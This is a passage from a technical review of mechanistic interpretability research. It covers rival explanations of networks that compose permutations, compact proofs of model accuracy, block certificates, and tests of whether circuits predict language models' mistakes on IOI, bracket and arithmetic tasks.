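Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine shuffles, and proposed this program:

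```
A = matrix for a
B = matrix for b
for each possible answer c:
    score[c] = trace(A · B · inverse of the matrix for c)
output the c with the highest score
```

The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. If we write a shuffle as a 5 × 5 table of ones and zeros, its trace is the number of cards that stay in place. When c is the right answer, its inverse undoes the combined shuffle, so all five cards stay in place and the score is 5. An answer that differs by one swap scores 3. The network uses two smaller versions of these matrices, which mathematicians call representations. One is four-dimensional and lowers every score by 1. The other is one-dimensional and records only whether the shuffle is odd or even. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the program becomes the Clock.

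In the main network, scores from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues used only those scores, the loss fell by 70%. The embeddings used only the 17 dimensions, out of a possible 120, that the two representations require.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that nearly every neuron receives only a few distinct values, each shared by a whole coset of shuffles. One of their examples detects whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position 1. Shuffle b moves that card somewhere, and a then brings the card from some position to position 1. The combined shuffle makes the move only if these are the same position:

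| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from b, if it moves the card in position 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from a, if it moves the card here to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two inputs add up to zero exactly when the positions match. Any other sum rules out every answer that moves the card from 5 to 1. Because ReLU sets negative sums to zero, the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. There are 25 such moves, and knowing which ones occur is enough to identify the shuffle.

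One program multiplies matrices, and the other rules out answers move by move. Both teams intervened on their networks and got results that fitted their own program. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation, even for a task this well understood.

### A third program

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had left open how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' explanation required a neuron's inputs to cancel when the positions match. Many values satisfy this, but some of them would also make the inputs nearly cancel when the positions don't match, and the network would do badly.

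The third program uses a small set of vectors that the matrices merely rearrange. In the simplest case for S₅, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each card, and any shuffle of the cards shuffles the vectors in the same way. The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, which makes 25. With b and b′ for two of these vectors and v for a fixed vector, the neurons together give answer c the score

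```
− sum over all pairs (b, b′) of
      [b · matrix(x⁻¹ c y⁻¹) · b′] × ReLU(v · b − v · b′)
```

where x and y are the two shuffles in the input. The score depends on c only through x⁻¹ c y⁻¹, which leaves every card in place exactly when c is the right answer. The pattern of scores is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs. If the circuit gets one pair right, it gets them all right.

The new program also explains why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned one of the two four-dimensional representations of S₅ much more often than the other. For the less common one, the smallest suitable set has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25. More generally, the size of the smallest set, unlike the dimension, predicts how often networks learn each representation.

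### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A compact proof uses an explanation to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of all inputs. It consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the result is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. An explanation does well if the bound is tight, meaning close to the true accuracy, and the calculation is short.

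The length of the calculation and the tightness of the bound both matter. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without any understanding, but it requires the longest calculation. Claiming that the accuracy is at least 0% requires no calculation but is useless. A good explanation should allow a shorter calculation than running every input and a better bound than 0%.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They use a simple program in which the single attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

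Grouping the inputs can shorten the proof. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that the network is right on an input such as 10, 20, 60, 30 if it is right on certain simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 10, 10, 60, 30 and 20, 20, 60, 30. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, which makes the number of cases on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. It also reuses intermediate results to reduce the computation for each case.

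Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the finding that the attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, and hardly at all on the last number or the order. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst case. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that always substitutes the most harmful value possible.

| Proof | Proved accuracy, on average | Approximate number of operations |
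|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Its advantage grows with the length of the list. Each extra number multiplies the number of operations needed to check every input by more than 64, whereas the number needed for the second proof grows only with the square of the length.

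The bounds also varied with how well the explanation fits. Some proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number. Among networks tested with the same type of proof, those where this is closer to true tended to get better bounds.

A bound on accuracy doesn't show whether a program predicts the network's mistakes. But the method works with any score that a computer can calculate, so a researcher could bound the network's agreement with the program instead.

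### Why small errors give weak bounds

The last two rows of the table differ only in how the proof adds up worst cases, but the better method doubled the proved accuracy. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to the right answer's lead and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. A proof that bounds the parts separately has to use 0 for the first and −10 for the second, although no single value of y gives both. The better proof first moves the average effect of y from one part to the other, so that the two mostly cancel before taking the worst cases.

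This only works when somebody knows how the parts are related. The errors left over after an explanation usually look like noise. If there are 100 such errors of size 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 in case they all have the same sign. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost never fail, but the proof can't guarantee that any of its answers is correct.

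Multiplying matrices makes the problem worse. Gross and colleagues could replace the whole matrix of attention scores with a very simple one with little effect on the bound. When they instead simplified each of the matrices that are multiplied to produce it, the possible error grew by orders of magnitude and the bound became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, and suggest that future work might settle for arguments about the typical case. Redwood's researchers had a similar worry about tests that penalise an explanation for leaving out harmless noise. The penalty is larger in a proof, which has to use the worst possible value of the noise instead of its actual value.

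### What the proofs decided

For the shuffling networks, Wu and colleagues used a proof with four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find a lower bound on the right answer's lead in the idealised network.
3. Find an upper bound on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs of shuffles for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

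If the lead is 8 and the reduction is at most 5, the real network must be right. If the reduction could be 9, the proof counts the pair as wrong, even though the network may get it right. With the third program, one run of the idealised network is enough for the second step, because the pattern of scores is always the same.

They trained 100 networks on S₅. The proof based on cosets gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. The proof based on the third program gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 networks and 50.4% on average. It took about 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every pair. The time saved hardly matters at this size, so the shorter calculation is useful mainly as evidence that the explanation captures real structure.

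Most networks got a bound of either 0% or nearly 100%, which the average doesn't show. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that the third program doesn't fit 45 of the networks. In some, the supposedly fixed vector v varies from neuron to neuron, and in others, neurons for some of the pairs are missing. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. The failed proofs revealed gaps in the explanation that an average over successful examples might have hidden.

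The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues accept that theirs may have been too pessimistic. Their stronger argument comes from a control, in which they repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that they knew the coset explanation couldn't fit and got similar results. So although those interventions could have counted against the explanation, passing them gave it little support. The evidence for the third program is that it accounts for both earlier observations, explains which representations networks tend to learn, and gives tight proofs for about half of the networks.

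McCracken and colleagues later cited the coset circuits as a refutation of the matrix program, and they expect approximate cosets in every group. But they tested only modular addition, and the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had both properties at once.

In the newest work on these networks, *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated before training which 16 dimensions of the 120-dimensional embedding space a network needs for S₅, using only the multiplication table. These are the dimensions of one four-dimensional representation. Unrestricted networks took a median of 64,050 training steps to reach 95% accuracy on new pairs. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to the predicted dimensions, the median fell to 150 steps.

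They also restricted the embeddings to dimensions that don't distinguish all the shuffles, and calculated the highest accuracy still possible. For instance, if the embeddings encode only whether each shuffle is odd or even, the network can only narrow the answer down to 60 shuffles, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 in 60. The restricted networks reached the calculated limits but did not exceed them.

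These are strong tests of what the embeddings contain, and they support the matrix program on that point. They don't show how the neurons combine the embeddings, which is where the rival programs differ. The theory of Jeong and colleagues also leaves two representations tied for S₅. Both are four-dimensional, so they must be the two that need 25 and 100 neurons, and the difference in neuron count is a reason networks would usually learn the one that needs 25.

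### Certificates for transformer blocks

Nobody has such a program for a whole language model, and checking every input is impossible. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, offers a more modest kind of guarantee. BlockCert takes one block of a transformer, usually an attention layer and an MLP, and writes it out in a simple standard form. It then issues a certificate, a file that another person's computer can check. The certificate records:

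- the model, the block and the prompts;
- the largest and average differences between the outputs of the original block and the extracted one;
- the share of tokens on which the difference is at most a small threshold, such as 0.01;
- how much of the model's loss comes from tokens that the replacement hardly affects;
- digital fingerprints of the files, which reveal any later change.

Andric tested GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A block usually passed if it met the threshold on at least 94% of tokens and the tokens it hardly affected made up at least 90% of the loss. Replacing all 22 blocks in TinyLlama changed the perplexity on ten difficult prompts by only 0.00006, from about 253.

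This is much less surprising than it sounds, because the extracted blocks contain the original weights. Andric copied them without simplification, so the only differences come from small variations in how the two versions do the arithmetic. The certificate shows that the copy works on these prompts, which contain 251 tokens in all. It doesn't cover other prompts or explain what the weights do. The extracted blocks are runnable code, but they are as hard to understand as the original.

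The certificates could be more useful if the extracted block were a short program. Each certificate would then record the exact program tested, the inputs used and the error found, so other researchers could repeat the check.

Andric also proved a theorem about the whole model and had a computer check the proof. If each extracted block has an error of at most ε on every possible input, and each block can enlarge a difference in its input by at most a factor L, then

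```
total error ≤ sum over blocks of (ε of the block × product of L for all later blocks)
```

The certificates don't establish the first condition, because they measure errors only on particular prompts. The second condition makes the bound enormous. For the five TinyLlama blocks in the paper's summary, the estimated limits on L are between 160,000 and 600,000. Even with a factor of 100,000 for each of the 21 later blocks, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to about 2 × 10¹⁰², whereas the largest error Andric measured was about 2.

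In one experiment, a change grew far less than this worst case allows. Andric weakened the MLP in block 15 to make TinyLlama refuse harmful requests more often, and refusals rose from none to three out of 12. The edit changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final vectors by up to 42.23. The six later blocks together therefore enlarged the change about tenfold, while a factor of 100,000 per block would have allowed 10³⁰.

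## Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Proofs and exhaustive checks work only for small networks. For a language model, researchers can write down what the pseudo-code predicts for inputs that weren't used to find it, then run the model on them. Predictions about the model's mistakes are the most informative, because any program that does the task correctly will predict the right answers.

### Sentences that repeat both names

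The three-step program for indirect object identification (IOI) drops repeated names and outputs the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested it on sentences that break its main assumption. They added "Mary was happy" to the middle of prompts like the one about Mary and John, so that both names occur twice. In another set, they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs three times.

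Read literally, the program drops both names and has no answer left. Nainani and colleagues also consider a looser reading, in which the model suppresses the most frequent name. On that reading, the program should answer "John" when "Mary" occurs three times.

GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" on average. The table gives the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over 200 prompts of each kind:

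| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

A difference of 2.12 gives "Mary" odds of about 8 to 1, or a probability of 89% if only the two names are considered. This is the model's typical confidence. Wang and colleagues had found that its accuracy was lower on similar prompts.

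The program is therefore wrong about these prompts on either reading. Oddly, the circuit's 26 heads also do better on their own than the whole model does. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the mean ablation of everything outside the circuit. The published circuit includes the connections that carry information about the second "John" to the duplicate token heads, but it has none for a second "Mary", because the original prompts didn't contain one. The test thus removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated, and the heads suppress only "John". One of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the isolated circuit.

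When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits, they found the same 26 heads. They had to add 10 connections to the original 110 for the prompts with two Marys, and 20 for those with three. The enlarged circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference.

The list of heads carries over to the new prompts, but the program doesn't. The program only distinguishes repeated names from unrepeated ones, whereas the heads lower each repeated name's score by an amount that varies, and usually lower the score of "John" more. The size of the reduction depends partly on word order. The model does better when the right name comes first in the sentence, and an attention head in an early layer attends mostly to whichever name came first. A corrected program would need a variable for how strongly the model suppresses each name, and a rule for setting it. Nainani and colleagues left that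 rule to later work, so their account explains the average drop in performance but doesn't predict which prompts the model will get wrong.

### Do circuits make the model's mistakes?

GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on the original prompts, where the program always gives the right name. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues measured how many of a model's mistakes its circuits reproduce. They ran the full model on each prompt, took its highest-scoring answer from a fixed set of candidates, and separated the prompts it got right from those it got wrong. For each group, they counted how often a circuit chose the same answer as the model, so on a prompt the model got wrong, the circuit had to give the same wrong answer to count as a match.

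On 100,000 IOI prompts, the model chose the wrong name 884 times. Zhang and colleagues scored the circuits on all of these and on 10,000 of the other prompts. With averages in place of everything outside the circuit, they found:

| Circuit | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 99.1% | 41.7% |
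| Edge Pruning (trains a mask over connections) | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Tossing a coin would reproduce half of the model's mistakes, since there are only two candidate names. The circuits reproduce fewer because they usually give the right name where the model gives the wrong one. This failure is hard to see from overall agreement. The circuit found by hand agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, and the three-step program agrees on 99.1% even though it reproduces none of the mistakes.

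The three automatic methods searched for circuits that match the model's output probabilities, whether or not the model was right. Mistakes are rare in IOI, so they may have had little influence on the search. Their rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a small Gemma model was wrong on 38% of the examples used in the search, but a circuit with 1% of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

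Circuits reproduce a model's mistakes less often than its right answers. Part of this gap arises because models often make mistakes when two answers have nearly the same logit, and a small disturbance can then change the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with right answers whose logits were equally close. For a circuit in a Llama model, the gap on the science questions disappeared, with the circuit reproducing 54.9% of the mistakes and 46.7% of the comparable right answers. On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit.

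Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the IOI circuit was missing. They added 63 combinations of an attention head and a position in the sentence, choosing those that reproduced mistakes with little loss of agreement on right answers. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of mistakes reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of mistakes. Raising the score of the repeated name by a fixed amount reproduced only 20.4%, so the larger circuit does more than raise the wrong name's score uniformly.

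Many of the mistakes depend on the object being given. For the 137 mistakes that only the larger circuit reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads carry from the object, such as "bone", with what they would carry from "snack". The circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the prompts. When the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through those heads. This fits the finding in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* that many of the worst prompts for this circuit involve a kiss or a necklace.

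The three-step program has no variable for the object, so it is incomplete even on the 15 templates Wang and colleagues wrote it for. Zhang and colleagues did not establish which property of the object matters, so nobody can yet add a line to the program to predict which objects cause mistakes.

### Foreseeing mistakes in a bracket counter

A program is more convincing when it leads researchers to mistakes by the network that they had not seen before. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found an example in transformers they had trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons, so the network is easier to read.

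Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each offer a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They looked for the smallest circuit that still does each task well by training a mask that switches individual neurons and other small parts on or off. Parts that are switched off are held at their average value over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers of similar ability. They then worked out by hand how three of the circuits operate, spending about a day on each.

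One of these circuits decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In outline, its program is:

```
opened = 1 at every "[", 0 at every other token
depth  = average of opened over the text so far
answer = "]]" if depth > threshold, otherwise "]"
```

One attention head computes the average and another acts as the threshold. The RASP program for counting tokens used a start marker to turn an average back into a count. This network has no such step, so its measure of depth also depends on the length of the text. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15, the program gives:

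| Text so far | "[" | Tokens | `depth` | Program | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |

A program that matched brackets properly would get all four right. Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the full network. It closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment contained a stray bracket, and it closed a long nested list with only one. On long lists, the failures correlated with the size of the activation matched to `depth`. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

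The program could easily have failed this test, so passing it is better evidence than a high circuit score. But Gao and colleagues report chosen examples and a trend, not how often the program and the network agree on random lists. Ordinary transformers might also fail on long lists for other reasons, so the shared weakness doesn't mean the network runs the same program.

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing. They restricted each part of a circuit to two values instead of making same-value swaps. This worked for some tasks but not others. They also used averages for everything outside the circuit instead of making free swaps, and early experiments suggested that a test using resampling would be much harder to pass. They think little is lost by using averages, because an unusual activation should harm a circuit more often than it helps, and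 because removing the circuits from the full model badly damaged its performance.

*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reproduced the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the models compute. This objection applies less to the bracket program than to most explanations, since its predictions came true in the full model, but its domain is still narrow. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes that a component can have different functions on different inputs, and tests whether single weights can be understood across all the training data.

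### When the inputs change

An explanation can also match a network closely on familiar inputs and fail on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using two-layer transformers trained on strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. The second layer attends to the most recent bracket that is still open. Researchers often simplify such a layer before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most.

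The simplified network, which kept only four directions, gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and that the network needs finer facts for harder strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the effect in another small network. Keeping two directions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but a harder feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

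A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues tried sending all of the second layer's attention to the token with the highest score, much as a person might when writing the layer as a program. The simplified network behaved almost the same as the original, except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where it made slightly fewer mistakes. A program written from it would therefore not have reproduced some of the original's mistakes. The decompiled networks that matched their programs only on short inputs later showed the same problem.

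The effect also appeared in somewhat larger models trained on Java code. Simplifying an attention head changed their predictions more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the models had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one head, which seems to be an induction head, agreement with the original was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other languages.

A program could still help with unfamiliar inputs if it showed when a network had stopped following it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One of their tasks asks whether the price of an item lies between two limits:

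```
above  = price > lower limit
below  = price < upper limit
answer = above and below
```

Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search on ordinary prompts to find the activations that match a program's variables. From each new prompt, they copied a variable's activation into runs on prompts the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as the program predicts. If they did, the model had probably computed the variable correctly on the new prompt, so the method predicted that its answer there was right.

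They compared this with relying on the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Score using the program | Best score using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 |
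| Prices, another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 |

The program-based method did best in eight of ten such comparisons, but confidence did slightly better on the exam's ordinary questions, with 0.810 against 0.785. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a good program, since questions about law and algebra have little in common except their format.

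The method predicts whether the model will be right, not which wrong answer it will give. It also has to run the model on the new prompt, whereas the bracket program could predict failures from the text alone. A variable that passes interchange interventions may still predict mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but did little to predict whether it was right, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

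### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Some behaviour may have no short program. Small networks trained only on modular addition can follow compact programs such as the Clock. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found a much less tidy method in four general language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in which each number is a single token.

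A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the performance. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the numbers, and many of them raise the logits of answers that fit it. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and favours answers in that range. Others respond to remainders, patterns of digits or two equal numbers. Put as a program, the account is:

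```
for each neuron n:
    strength = how strongly n responds to the two numbers
    for each possible answer c:
        score[c] += strength · (weight of n for c)
output the c with the highest score
```

Suppose that three rules together solve a subtraction problem, though none of them does the subtraction alone. One favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and the third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Of the candidates 158, 168 and 178, only 158 fits all three rules, and it is the right answer.

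Nikankin and colleagues assigned a rule to 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% to about 66% on the prompts that rule covers, and did less harm to other prompts. In another test, removing the neurons whose rules fit a particular prompt did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit.

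The rules are less helpful for predicting mistakes. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, although Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that the model fails when too few rules apply. The neurons together boosted the correct number slightly less when the model was wrong, but this is close to restating that the model chose a different number.

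Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a more compact account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, which combines circular patterns with a straight line, and propose that the models add using a version of the Clock. The two accounts may overlap, because a neuron that responds to one part of a circle would appear to implement a rule about remainders.

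How much the circles explain seems to depend on the model. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, October 2026) found 22 directions that control the answer in a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion parameters. The 11 most wave-like accounted for 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in a Llama 3.1 model.

Gemma also writes numbers one digit at a time, and Nikankin and colleagues warned that such models might work differently. Juan and colleagues swapped one number for another that starts with the same digit, using only directions that barely affect the digit being written. The first digit stayed the same, and the next one changed to fit the new number in 77.6% of cases. A program for this model therefore needs a variable that holds the whole result while the model writes it out.

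Other work supports the partial rules but suggests that they vary with the format of the problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that within each of three Llama 3 models, many of the same neurons matter for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these neurons help produce the answer, so copying their activations may simply supply it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, although the partial overlap was well above chance. A list of rules written for symbols would therefore be partly wrong for word problems.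 *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

### Whether a long list explains

About 500,000 additions of two whole numbers have a result below 1,000. A list of 3,200 rules is much shorter than a table of those sums, but much longer than the method children learn at school. Length alone doesn't make the list a bad explanation, because if the model really adds up thousands of small contributions to its answer, a short program would describe it incorrectly, even if it were much easier to read.

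A better objection is that the rules leave out much of what decides the answer. "Favours answers from 150 to 180" doesn't specify how strongly, and the winning answer depends on the exact strengths. Anyone running the list as a program has to take those numbers from the network, and so partly copies it. The conditions also hide some of the arithmetic. If a neuron is active when a difference lies between 150 and 180, the network has already estimated that difference, and the rule doesn't explain how. So the list is better at explaining how the model combines its clues than where they come from.

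Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with it, which is the standard Shlegeris proposed. A program used to forecast a model's answers to familiar kinds of question needs to match those answers, including the wrong ones, but its steps can differ from the model's. Even a table of past error rates might be enough.

An explanation's steps matter more for unfamiliar inputs. A program that counted brackets correctly would agree with Gao and colleagues' network on short lists but would not predict its failures on long ones. The averaging step made it possible to foresee those failures.

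A model's intermediate steps matter to anyone who wants to change the model or know what it worked out along the way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a kind of replacement network whose features can write to several later layers at once. In a toy model with known steps, the replacement turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, yet its outputs still matched the model's. If the question were the capital of the state containing Dallas, such an explanation might go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" and skip "Texas". It would predict the answer, but not the effect of replacing Texas with California inside the model.
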